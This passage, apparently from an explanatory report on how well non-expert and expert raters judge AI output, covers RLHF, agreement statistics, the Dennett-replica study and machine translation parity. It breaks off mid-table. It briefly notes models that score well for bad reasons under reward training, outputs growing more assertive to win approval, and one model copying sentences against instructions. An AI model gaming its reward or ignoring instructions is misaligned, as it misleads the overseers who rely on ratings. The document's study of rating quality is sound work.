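# Whose judgment counts when AI output convinces non-experts

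## Why it matters who judges

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge what the systems produce. A rater is anyone who does this for an experiment, an evaluation or the training of a model. Raters read one or more outputs, such as answers, summaries or translations, and say which is best or whether a given one is good enough. Developers report the ratings as evidence of quality and train models to get better ones.

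Language models now write medical advice, translations and research reports, and many of the people who approve this work could not have produced it. Some could not find an error in it. An expert is a rater who has demonstrated skill at the judgment in question, and a novice is one who has not. Credentials such as degrees and job titles are evidence of that skill, but sometimes poor evidence. How much weight a novice's approval deserves depends on what the novice was judging, how often novices approve bad work, and how much of the work was bad to begin with.

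### From a rating to a model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, made ratings central to chatbots. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process step by step. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a set of prompts. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's outputs for the same prompt. Each ranking breaks up into pairs (nine outputs give 36), and each pair records which output the rater preferred.

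Those pairs trained a reward model, a second model that predicts raters' approval and takes their place from then on. It scores each output, and training adjusts the scores until the gap between two outputs' scores predicts how often raters would prefer one output to the other. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because a model trained too hard to raise its score can drift into outputs that score well for bad reasons.

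The scores in that last step come from the reward model, not from raters. The model was trained on raters' rankings, which do not record why a rater preferred an answer or whether that answer was true. If raters regularly believe confident mistakes and rank them highly, the reward model will give such mistakes high scores.

The method worked by OpenAI's main measure, which was the preference of contractors, mostly the same ones whose rankings had been used to train the model. They preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time when the two models were the same size. They also preferred the outputs of a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to those of GPT-3. A second group, who had produced no training data, gave similar results, so the preference probably wasn't a quirk of the first group. Both groups could still have made the same mistakes.

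Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that reward models and evaluation metrics both score outputs, one to change a model and the other to report on it. So errors that raters tend to miss can be reinforced in training and then missed again in the evaluation that should have caught them.

RLHF is now one of several parts of training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to, for example, a mathematics problem. Lambert also describes how AI models now provide much of the feedback that people used to give. Neither change removes the need for human raters, because essays and medical advice rarely have an answer that a program can check, and someone still has to decide whether an AI judge judges well.

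### Three questions for a rater

A researcher can ask a rater to judge who wrote a text, which of two texts is better, or whether a text is correct. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Most people are bad at telling whether AI wrote a text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of readers' suspicions in Amazon reviews, summarises earlier work in which 4,600 participants across six experiments tried to pick out AI-written self-presentations. They were right 50–52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Practised people do far better. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, recruited 19 native speakers of nine languages, all of whom researched or worked with language models, and found an average accuracy of 87.6%. But accuracy was 100% on Russian news and only 50.1% on short tweets in Arabic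 dialects, so even this one skill did not extend to every kind of text.

Wang and colleagues also asked which text their raters preferred. The ability to recognize machine text did not come with a preference for human text. Preferences split about evenly between the two, and where raters could not clearly tell the source, they leaned toward the machine text.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of online workers score outputs for overall quality, by whatever criteria they liked, while another group marked the same outputs for ten types of error. Refusals to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, and carefully checked a sample of the outputs themselves. Although the workers had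 been asked directly whether the text was factually wrong, they missed factual errors throughout, and missed more of them in the assertive outputs. The researchers admit that their own labels were not strictly unbiased, but such bias would not easily explain the direction of the result.

Instructions can also change which question a rater answers. OpenAI told the InstructGPT contractors to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A contractor who followed both instructions correctly could rank the same two outputs in opposite orders.

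### Repeating, agreeing and being right

Reliability is how closely a rater repeats their own judgment of the same thing. A teacher who gives an essay 14 out of 20 in March and, having forgotten it, gives it 9 in June has poor reliability. Consensus is agreement between different raters, such as two teachers who give the essay 14 and 15. Validity is how closely judgments match the quality they are supposed to measure, so marks for historical accuracy are valid if essays with fewer errors get higher marks. Calibration is how closely a rater's confidence matches how often they are right. If a teacher is 90% sure about each of 100 essays that the student wrote it unaided, the teacher is well calibrated if about 90 of those judgments are right and overconfident if only 60 are.

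Reliability and consensus are easy to measure because they need no answer key, and researchers often report them when readers want to know about validity. A teacher who marks essays purely by length will give the same essay the same mark every time, and a school full of such teachers will agree perfectly, but their marks will measure only length.

Poor reliability does lower validity, however. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's past judgments, then compared the two on new cases. The formula used only the clinician's own habits but applied them consistently, and it was almost always more accurate.

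The level of consensus helps show which cases are hard. Kurvers, Hertwig and Herzog studied diagnosticians who read the same mammograms or spinal images twice. The true diagnoses were known from follow-up. The more the diagnosticians disagreed about a case, the less confident they were individually.

Raw agreement flatters raters. Two people who each approve 90% of outputs at random, without reading them, will agree on 82% of them: both approve 81% and both reject 1%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement observed, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, and divides by the most that anyone could have achieved above chance:

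kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two raters agree on 85% of outputs, and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, their kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If chance agreement is 50% for a choice between two outputs, their kappa was about 0.45, which is well above chance but far from perfect agreement.

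Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree, if nearly every item deserves the same answer. Hosking and colleagues used Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that is less affected by this problem. Agreement was 0.94 on whether an output was a refusal, which anyone can see, and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, which takes work to check.

For scores on a scale, researchers use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things being judged rather than from the raters. If differences between essays have a variance of 9, and teachers' disagreements about the same essay add a variance of 3, the intraclass correlation is 9/12, or 0.75. Averaging the marks of four teachers cuts the variance from disagreement to 0.75 and raises the correlation to 0.92, so it matters whether a published number describes one rater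 or a panel. Only some versions count a rater's uniform harshness as disagreement. Both statistics can measure consensus, by comparing two raters, or reliability, by comparing one rater's first and second attempts.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, and half are sound, meaning correct and fit for their purpose. A novice and an expert each approve 90% of the sound outputs, but the novice approves 60% of the unsound ones and the expert only 15%. The two raters differ only in their false positive rate, which is the share of unsound outputs that a rater approves.

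| Sound outputs in 1,000 | Rater | Sound and approved | Unsound and approved | Share of approved outputs that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Novice | 450 | 300 | 60% |
| 500 | Expert | 450 | 75 | 86% |
| 100 | Novice | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| 100 | Expert | 90 | 135 | 40% |

If half the outputs are sound, the novice's approval raises the chance that an output is sound only from 50% to 60%. If just a tenth are sound, an output that the expert approves is still more likely to be unsound than sound.

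An approval multiplies the odds that an output is sound by the rater's approval rate for sound work divided by their false positive rate. That factor is 90/60, or 1.5, for the novice and 90/15, or 6, for the expert. Suppose that only a tenth of the outputs are sound and someone wants approved outputs to be sound 90% of the time. The odds must rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81, so a rater who approves 90% of sound work could approve only about 1% of unsound work. Raters need this level of accuracy on hard tasks, where models fail most.

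Five novices who all approve, and whose mistakes are independent, would multiply the odds by about 7.6, which is more than the single expert would. If the same authoritative tone misleads all five, the factor stays at 1.5. The experiment on assertive outputs suggests that raters do share such mistakes, and Hosking and colleagues add preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes outputs more assertive. A developer therefore can't measure the false positive rate once and rely on it.

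### When experience produces skill

The expert in that example has a low false positive rate by assumption. Real professionals may or may not have one, and years of experience are not enough to show that they do.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, tried to explain why studies of decision-making kept finding that experts blundered, while cognitive science kept finding that they were very good. Shanteau's answer was that decision researchers had studied clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists had studied subjects like physics. In this theory, competence requires knowledge, certain psychological traits, cognitive skill, sound decision strategies and a suitable task. Earlier research had mostly ignored the task. Those who showed real expertise included livestock judges, chess masters, grain inspectors and astronomers, while those who performed poorly despite their experience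 included stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and college admissions officers.

Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accept that skilled intuition requires an environment with regular cues to what is going on, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Long-range political forecasters lack such regular cues, and in Philip Tetlock's research highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

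Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can give accurate feedback only where the task is predictable. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made the hunches come true.

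Professionals can also be expert at some of their tasks and not at others, which is why nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable but much worse at recognizing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. They also say that professionals have trouble telling where their own skill ends, because a wrong intuition can feel just like a right one.

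Feedback can quickly improve people's judgment when there are cues to learn from. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, one by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asked which was the human's. In one condition, participants got no results until the end. In the other, they learned after every pair whether they had been right, and their accuracy and calibration improved over 17 pairs. Without feedback, people made the most errors when they felt most confident.

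People who rate AI output seldom find out whether their judgments were right. A contractor who prefers one answer about tax law to another, for example, usually doesn't learn which was correct. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors with a test of their sensitivity to different groups' preferences and their ability to identify harmful content, then gave them detailed instructions and a chat room for questions. Such guidance can teach people to apply a company's guidelines consistently, but it gives them little practice at catching wrong answers in a field they don't know. A physician who rates medical answers is better prepared, having seen which patients recovered and which did not. But judging a machine's written advice may be a separate skill from treating patients.

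## Can experts tell a language model from Daniel Dennett?

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) tested whether people who have read an author for years can recognize a new paragraph by that author. The author was Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher best known for work on consciousness and free will.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind InstructGPT, by continuing its training on Dennett's writing. In a 2025 blog post looking back on the experiment, *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, Eric Schwitzgebel puts the training material at 15 books and 269 articles. The researchers asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, then asked the model the same ones, collecting one answer per question from Dennett and four from the model. They did not pick out the model's better answers, and Schwitzgebel calls some of the answers they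 used duds. Participants read a question with its five short answers and tried to pick Dennett's, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

GPT-3 dates from 2020, so these scores are poor evidence of how well experts would do against a model from late 2026. But the experiment compared how people with very different knowledge judged the same answers, and some of those answers show how knowledgeable readers went wrong.

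### What each group knew

The participants were 25 experts on Dennett's work, 302 readers of philosophy blogs and 98 ordinary people recruited online. The researchers had predicted that the experts would pick Dennett's answer 80% of the time.

| Group | Participants | Correct | Share of items known, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 51% | 39% |
| Blog readers | 302 | 48% | 35% |
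| Online participants | 98 | 24% | 5% |

The last column corrects for lucky guesses. If a group knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses on the others, it gets a fifth of those others right as well:

score = k + 0.2 × (1 − k), so k = (score − 0.2) / 0.8

For the experts that is 0.31 / 0.8, or about 39%. The predicted score of 80% would have meant knowing 75%, so the experts knew about half as much as the researchers expected.

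The formula treats knowledge as all or nothing, but it rarely is. An expert who could always rule out three bad answers and then guessed between the other two would score 50% on average without knowing which answer was Dennett's. Some of the experts may have done something like this, since some of the answers were poor. The corrected figure is most useful for comparing groups, or for comparing this test with one that has a different chance rate. A score of 51% is well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, but it would be barely above chance if there were only two.

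The blog readers did almost as well as the experts, and with only 25 experts the three-point gap could easily be luck. Many of the blog readers may have known Dennett's work too, or general training in philosophy may have been enough to spot the weaker answers.

Some of the drop from 51% to 24% may come from a difference in the questions rather than in expertise. The researchers asked the experts and blog readers which answer was Dennett's, but they asked the online participants, who could not be expected to know his views, which answer came from an actual human philosopher. An expert could reject an answer because Dennett would never have said it, while a novice had to look for general signs of a human mind in five answers that all sounded like the same philosopher. The researchers could have separated the two effects by putting the novices' question to some of the experts.

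### Where the experts went right and wrong

Two of the ten questions were about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, both of whom Dennett knew. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* notes that Dennett's use of their first names in his answers was a clue. A participant who noticed it could pick the right answer without understanding the philosophy, so the experts' 51% may overstate how well they recognized Dennett's thinking.

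On two other questions, experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's. The first was about free will, and the second asked whether anyone could ever build a robot that has beliefs. The machine's most popular answer to the second was that people could and perhaps already had, and it mentioned the robots that Rodney Brooks's group was building at MIT. Dennett answered that today's smart machines have no beliefs, because they are not autonomous and cannot act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". Eleven of the 25 experts picked the machine's answer and five picked Dennett's.

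The experts weren't guessing on this item, although five out of 25 is exactly the chance rate and the correction for guessing would put their knowledge at zero. If they had guessed, each answer would have received about five votes, but one received eleven. The experts knew that Dennett was famous for holding, in the 1970s and 1980s, that anything has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is a good way to predict its behaviour. He explicitly included chess machines, and he liked to mention Brooks's robots. Late in life he became much more sceptical about AI, but only a small part of his published work reflects that change.

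The novices did better here, with 38% choosing Dennett's answer. They were looking for the answer written by a human, and the joke about the baby may have helped them recognize it.

### How a copy can look more typical than the original

Suppose an author defends a view in 90 papers and drops it in the last ten. A model trained on all 100 will usually produce the old view. An expert who has read all 100 and has to guess which of several answers the author wrote will also lean toward the old view. That guess is reasonable, but it is wrong when the author's view has changed. Schwitzgebel describes a digital replica as a snapshot or an average of a person's output over time. Real people's answers differ somewhat from their own average, because they have new thoughts or feel like making a joke.

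The 2023 paper raises the possibility of a "supernormal" Dennett. In the study of animal behaviour, a supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated imitation that can provoke a stronger response than the real thing. Herring gull chicks, for example, peck more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a parent's head. Similarly, a language model that produced Dennett's best-known positions more reliably than he did could outscore him in a test of who sounds like Dennett.

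The researchers behind the Dennett experiment stress that it was not a Turing test, since participants could not talk to the author of an answer. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes a later three-party Turing test, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when researchers had instructed it to adopt a persona. A machine that judges could not tell from a person would have scored 50%. Without the persona the figure fell sharply, so the result applies only to the model with those particular instructions.

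Replicas can also lose what is distinctive about a person. Schwitzgebel thinks the Dennett model caught the content of Dennett's work better than its wit. The philosopher Matti Häyry interviewed an online replica of Peter Singer, whom he knows well. Häyry reports in *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?* (2025) that the answers were close to what Singer would say, except that the replica tended to avoid confrontation at crucial points. Singer had the same impression. These are two people's unblinded reactions to one conversation, but they suggest that a longer exchange gives an expert more evidence than five short paragraphs do.

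### What happened when researchers trained novices

The online participants' poor score was no surprise, because OpenAI had already run a similar test when it introduced GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), people who read news articles of about 500 words identified the machine-written ones with 52% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Their accuracy was 88% with a deliberately bad model, so they were trying to tell the difference.

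Clark, August and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* and asked raters for their reasons. They recruited 780 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person read five passages of a little over 100 words, all of one type (stories, local news or recipes), and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. Raters were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, released in 2019, and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3. They were about equally confident with either model, calling about half of the passages "definitely" human or "definitely" machine-written.

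The raters' reasons help explain their failure. In a sample of 150 comments on the GPT-3 task, raters mentioned form, such as spelling and tone, nearly twice as often as content. They disagreed about whether spelling mistakes proved that the author was a human or a machine. Many believed that a machine could not write about feelings or intentions. When GPT-3 wrote a story about a pirate who wanted to be home with his wife and son, one rater thought a machine could not have described such a character.

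Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 new raters one of three kinds of brief training:

- Written instructions, which told raters to watch for repetition and factual errors and to pay less attention to grammar and style, brought accuracy to 52%.
- Three practice passages, with the right answer and an explanation after each guess, brought it to 55%.
- Three practice pairs, each with one human and one machine passage from the same prompt, brought it to 53%.

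Only the practice passages produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy overall, and even that improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. These raters did pay more attention to content, with comments about it rising from about 25% to 50% of the total. But their confidence rose more than their accuracy. They gave "definite" answers about 65% of the time, up from about 50%, and still got nearly half of the passages wrong, so their increased confidence was not good evidence that the training had worked.

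Three examples may be too few. In the experiment by Milička and colleagues, the Czech readers who got feedback after each of 17 pairs improved. Readers in that experiment had also started with wrong ideas, such as expecting machine text to be stylistically rigid. Long practice may help even more. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that frequent users detect AI text accurately with no special training.

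### What a pass shows

When raters cannot pick out the machine's text, people tend to say that the machine has passed. They then often move from a modest claim to much larger ones:

1. The raters' scores did not differ significantly from chance.
2. These raters found no difference that they could use in texts this short.
3. There is no difference between the machine's texts and the person's.
4. The machine's texts are as good as the person's.

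None of these claims follows from the one above it without a further premise.

The 98 online participants averaged 1.20 correct answers out of five, where guessing would give 1.00. The p-value was 0.09, which means that a group of pure guessers would average at least that far from 1.00 about 9% of the time. That misses the usual 5% threshold, so the researchers could not rule out guessing. They also could not rule out some knowledge, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.97 to 1.44 correct answers, or 19% to 29%. After correcting for guessing, that range is compatible with participants knowing anywhere from none to 11% of the items.

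A small study will often miss a real ability. To show that raters are close to chance, a researcher has to decide in advance how large a departure would matter and then collect enough data to exclude it. Clark and colleagues come much closer to meeting this standard. Their 390 raters on the GPT-3 task made 1,950 judgments with 49.9% accuracy, give or take about two percentage points. It is fair to conclude that such raters, on average, had almost no ability to tell GPT-3's passages from human ones.

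Many newer studies are far smaller. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices published in 2025 and 2026. Seventeen expressed doubt that people could beat chance, and six concluded that they could. In one of the 17, six raters judged half-marathon training plans and were right 67% of the time. This is weak evidence of skill, but it gives little reason to think the raters were only guessing.

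Ramos's own analysis has a related problem, because it calculates each confidence interval from the number of raters and ignores how many items each rater judged. In one of the studies, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy programme spotted AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. The analysis treats this as a sample of two, so the interval includes 50%, which is chance level. Two raters are too few to show what other assessors could do, but if these two judged many statements, they were plainly not guessing.

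An average can also hide skilled individuals. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people about news texts, some of them written by six language models, and concluded that participants could not reliably tell machine text from human text. People who claimed expertise in the subject were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.35. The study also asked whether the news was fake, but if the correlation holds for judgments about who wrote the text, some participants did better than guessing while others pulled the average down. With about two judgments per person, it would be hard to identify the skilled participants.

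Longer samples can also make an author easier to identify, so a model that passes for Dennett in one paragraph may not pass in a chapter. A rater who correctly identifies the author of a single paragraph 60% of the time would be right 73% of the time after judging nine paragraphs by one author separately and going with the majority verdict. This assumes that the clues in each paragraph are independent.

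Computers can find differences that readers are unlikely to notice. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) had six models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, imitate 100 Amazon reviewers from samples of their reviews. They trained a simple program to sort the human reviews and the imitations by source, using only counts of words and word pairs. It correctly labelled more than 95% of the human reviews. It was least accurate on Gemini 3 Pro's reviews, which it often labelled human, but that model had copied whole sentences from the samples despite instructions not to.

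Contractions such as "I've" and "don't" were among the program's most useful clues. Several appear twice in the published list, so the program may have relied partly on the difference between straight and curly apostrophes. Few readers would think to look for that, and it has nothing to do with a review's quality. Language models may now be strong detectors too. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that they can identify a text's human or AI author from a single sample.

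Raters who score below chance can also show that two kinds of text differ. One study that Ramos reviewed found that university instructors identified machine translations only 28% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. People who are wrong that consistently are responding to something in the text but misinterpreting it.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues treat the difficulty of telling the answers apart as a sign that the machine's were good. This reasoning has some force for their experts. Someone who knows Dennett's work would probably notice a confused or silly answer, so an answer that fooled many experts was probably neither. But the argument depends on the raters noticing bad work, and there is little reason to believe that novices who judge by spelling and tone would do so.

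It also depends on the quality of the human text. Clark and colleagues took their human stories from Reddit without filtering them for quality, so matching them did not show that a machine could match a good writer. And quality depends on what a text is for. The machine's answer about robots may be good philosophy, and it was a fair summary of what Dennett had mostly written, but it was wrong about what he believed when the researchers asked him.

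People can also tell human and machine text apart without thinking either is worse. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed participants justifications for moral and other choices, some written by people and some by language models. Participants identified the source more often than chance, though less than 75% of the time, and had no overall preference for the human justifications. In especially hard moral cases, they agreed more with the models' justifications. But they agreed less with justifications they believed a machine had written, whoever wrote them. A rater's guess about the source can thus affect a judgment meant to be about quality, which is a good reason to hide the source and ask about quality directly.

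Eric Schwitzgebel has since argued that authorship can matter even when a language model's text looks as good as an expert's. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), he writes that authorship by an expert human is stronger evidence that a view is worth thinking about than authorship by a language model. Readers rarely have time to test every argument, so they use what they know about the author. His argument would be weaker if models built up a better record than human experts, and it is weaker for readers who can check the work completely. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a related point about perfect fakes in art.

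### Asking philosophers about quality

*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a newer version of the Dennett experiment. It followed a group of philosophy students and scholars in China from 2023 to 2025. Each year the group wrote questions that they thought would best separate a human from a machine. Eleven philosophy professors answered one question each, and an OpenAI model answered all of them. The group then scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them, rather than guessing the author as in the Dennett experiment.

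| Year | Model | Machine's mean score | Professors' mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

By 2025 the machine was ahead on all six of the group's criteria, including originality (3.8 to 3.6). In interviews, the same people still said the machine lacked originality. Either they had not updated their opinion of AI to match their blind ratings, or the ratings missed something they cared about.

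The study was small, with 16 raters at the start, several of them undergraduates, and 12 at the end. The published results include no significance tests. The same 11 professors took part throughout, but their scores rose by almost half a point, so the questions or the raters' standards may have changed from year to year. Each participant received 40 yuan a year, roughly the price of a lunch, so the professors may not have given their best answers. The machine's answers scored higher than the ones these professors gave under those conditions, but the raters had chosen the questions and the criteria themselves.

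## Machine translation and the claim of human parity

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Microsoft published its data, and by August two other groups had re-evaluated the same translations with different raters and a different test and reached the opposite conclusion.

### How Microsoft measured parity

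*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) used a test of 2,001 sentences from news articles. The test came from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that runs competitions between systems. Microsoft bought new human translations because the ones supplied with the test contained errors, and hired bilingual crowd workers as raters. Each worker saw one Chinese sentence with one English translation and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The sentences came in random order, without the rest of the article. The researchers sometimes included a deliberately damaged translation and discarded the ratings of workers who failed to notice it.

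Some workers score everything higher than others do, so the researchers converted each score to standard deviations above or below that worker's average. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for the machine's translations and the human translator's. Their best system averaged 0.237 and the human translation 0.220.

Tests often find no difference because their samples are small, but Microsoft had at least 1,827 ratings of each system, enough to find a significant gap between the human translation and a cheaper one, which scored 0.141 and was made by correcting Google Translate's output. More ratings of the same kind would probably have confirmed that these workers saw little or no difference in these sentences. Hassan and colleagues limited their claim to this test and these human translations, and did not claim that the machine's output was free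 of errors.

### Changing the texts and the raters

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, noticed that half of the Chinese sentences were originally written in English. WMT had paid people to translate them into Chinese, and Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and the vocabulary of the sentences first written in Chinese was about 13% more varied than that of the translated ones.

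Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings using only the sentences first written in Chinese. On these sentences, the crowd workers scored the human translation significantly higher, by about 5 points out of 100. Part of the parity result therefore came from the choice of texts, and novices could detect a difference once the easier sentences were removed.

Toral and colleagues then ran their own comparison with two professional translators and three bilingual language technology researchers who had no translation qualifications. All five saw each Chinese sentence with the sentences before and after it, and ranked three English versions: the human translation, Microsoft's and Google Translate's. Toral's team turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method for estimating players' strength from match results, by counting each comparison as a match between translations.

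| Translation of text first written in Chinese | Professionals' score | Novices' score |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.25 | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Google Translate | −3.46 | −2.27 |

The novices easily saw that Google's version was worse, but their preference for the human translation over Microsoft's was not statistically significant, while the professionals' was. The professionals also agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13), though agreement was low in both groups.

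Five raters is a very small sample, as the researchers acknowledge. One of the professionals was a native English speaker and none of the novices were, so stronger English may explain some of the gap. A significant result in one group but not in the other does not by itself show that the groups differ.

The professionals did not favor human translations regardless of quality. One human translation of a passage about the Los Angeles Central Library misspelled "Angeles" and left out the words for "downtown" and "history". Both professionals ranked it below Microsoft's version, while two of the three novices thought the two were equally good.

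### Showing raters the whole article

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, used only professional translators as judges. The translators compared Microsoft's output with the human translation, sometimes sentence by sentence and sometimes as whole articles, and chose the better one or called a tie. Four of them saw the Chinese and judged accuracy, while another four saw only the English and judged which text was better English. All the texts were first written in Chinese.

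| Question | Shown | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy | Article | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Quality of English | Sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Quality of English | Article | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Even professionals had no significant preference between the human and machine translations when they judged the accuracy of single sentences, but with whole articles they significantly preferred the human translation. Leaving out ties, the share who chose the human translation rose from 46% for sentences to 58% for articles, a larger change than chance would usually produce if the judgments were independent.

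Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, which led to mistakes that can't be seen in any single sentence. One article was about a new app that the human translator always called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who saw just one of those sentences might accept the name, but anyone who read the article would notice that it kept changing.

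Expertise and context probably each make an existing difference easier to see. Raters don't seem to need both, since Microsoft's crowd workers had neither and still favoured the human translation of sentences originally written in Chinese. Professionals without context and novices with some context both failed to show a significant preference, but those two experiments used different tasks and only a few raters.

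The evidence that context affects ratings soon got stronger. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) cite WMT's English-to-Czech results in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*. In 2018, a machine system significantly outscored the human translation. In 2019, WMT gave raters more context and used only texts originally written in English, and the same system lost. The human lead in standardized scores was 11–22% when raters scored segments alone, 24% when they could see the surrounding document, and 39% when they scored whole documents.

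Läubli and colleagues also counted errors, because preferences alone can't show that the human translations were better. A bilingual member of the team checked the human and machine translations of 150 sentences without knowing which was which. The machine translations had at least one error in 118 sentences, and the human translations in 81.

The researchers also bought a second human translation, from a vendor whose editors had polished the English, and found errors in 103 of its sentences. The polishing had removed some content. Part of the meaning was missing from 62 sentences, compared with 34 in the machine translation. Professional translators did not significantly prefer this version to the machine translation for accuracy, even when they saw whole articles. A claim of parity with human translators therefore depends on which translator the researchers hired and what the editors did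 afterwards.

### Marking errors one at a time

A single score or preference doesn't record what a rater noticed. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues instead asked professional translators to mark individual errors, using a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM).

Suppose a German article contains the sentence "Der Minister wies den Vorwurf am Montag zurück." It means that the minister rejected the accusation on Monday. A machine translates it as "The minister withdrew the accusation on monday" and leaves out the full stop. The rating then works like this:

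1. The rater reads the translation beside the German, in its place in the article, and highlights each error, up to a maximum of five.
2. The rater gives each error a category. "Withdrew" is a mistranslation, which is an accuracy error. The small "m" is a spelling error and the missing full stop is a punctuation error, and both count as problems of fluency.
3. The rater decides how serious each error is. "Withdrew" is major, because it misleads the reader about what the minister did. The other two are minor. A rater who merely prefers "allegation" to "accusation" can mark that as neutral, at no cost to the translation.
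4. A formula adds up the penalties: 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor ones and 0.1 for minor punctuation. This translation gets 6.1 points. A perfect one gets 0, and one too garbled to analyse gets 25.
5. Two more raters do the same, and the researchers average the results. If one also gives 6.1 but the other considers the mistranslation minor and gives 2.1, the average is 4.8.

The system's score is the average over all segments, which are usually single sentences, and lower is better. In this example, a rater who knew no German could catch the small "m" and the missing full stop but not the error that matters.

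The penalties are partly a matter of choice. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5, which best combined stable rankings with the ability to distinguish systems. The marks still depend on professional opinion, but another translator can check whether a highlighted word is wrong.

### How the crowd compared with professionals

Freitag and colleagues applied this method to translations from WMT's 2020 competition, with six professional raters for each pair of languages. They also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals score the same translations from 0 to 6. Both groups used the same scale and could see the whole document, so this comparison is a better test of expertise than the experiment with five raters. However, each segment got three ratings from professionals and only one from the crowd.

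| Translation | Crowd (0–6) | Professionals (0–6) | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
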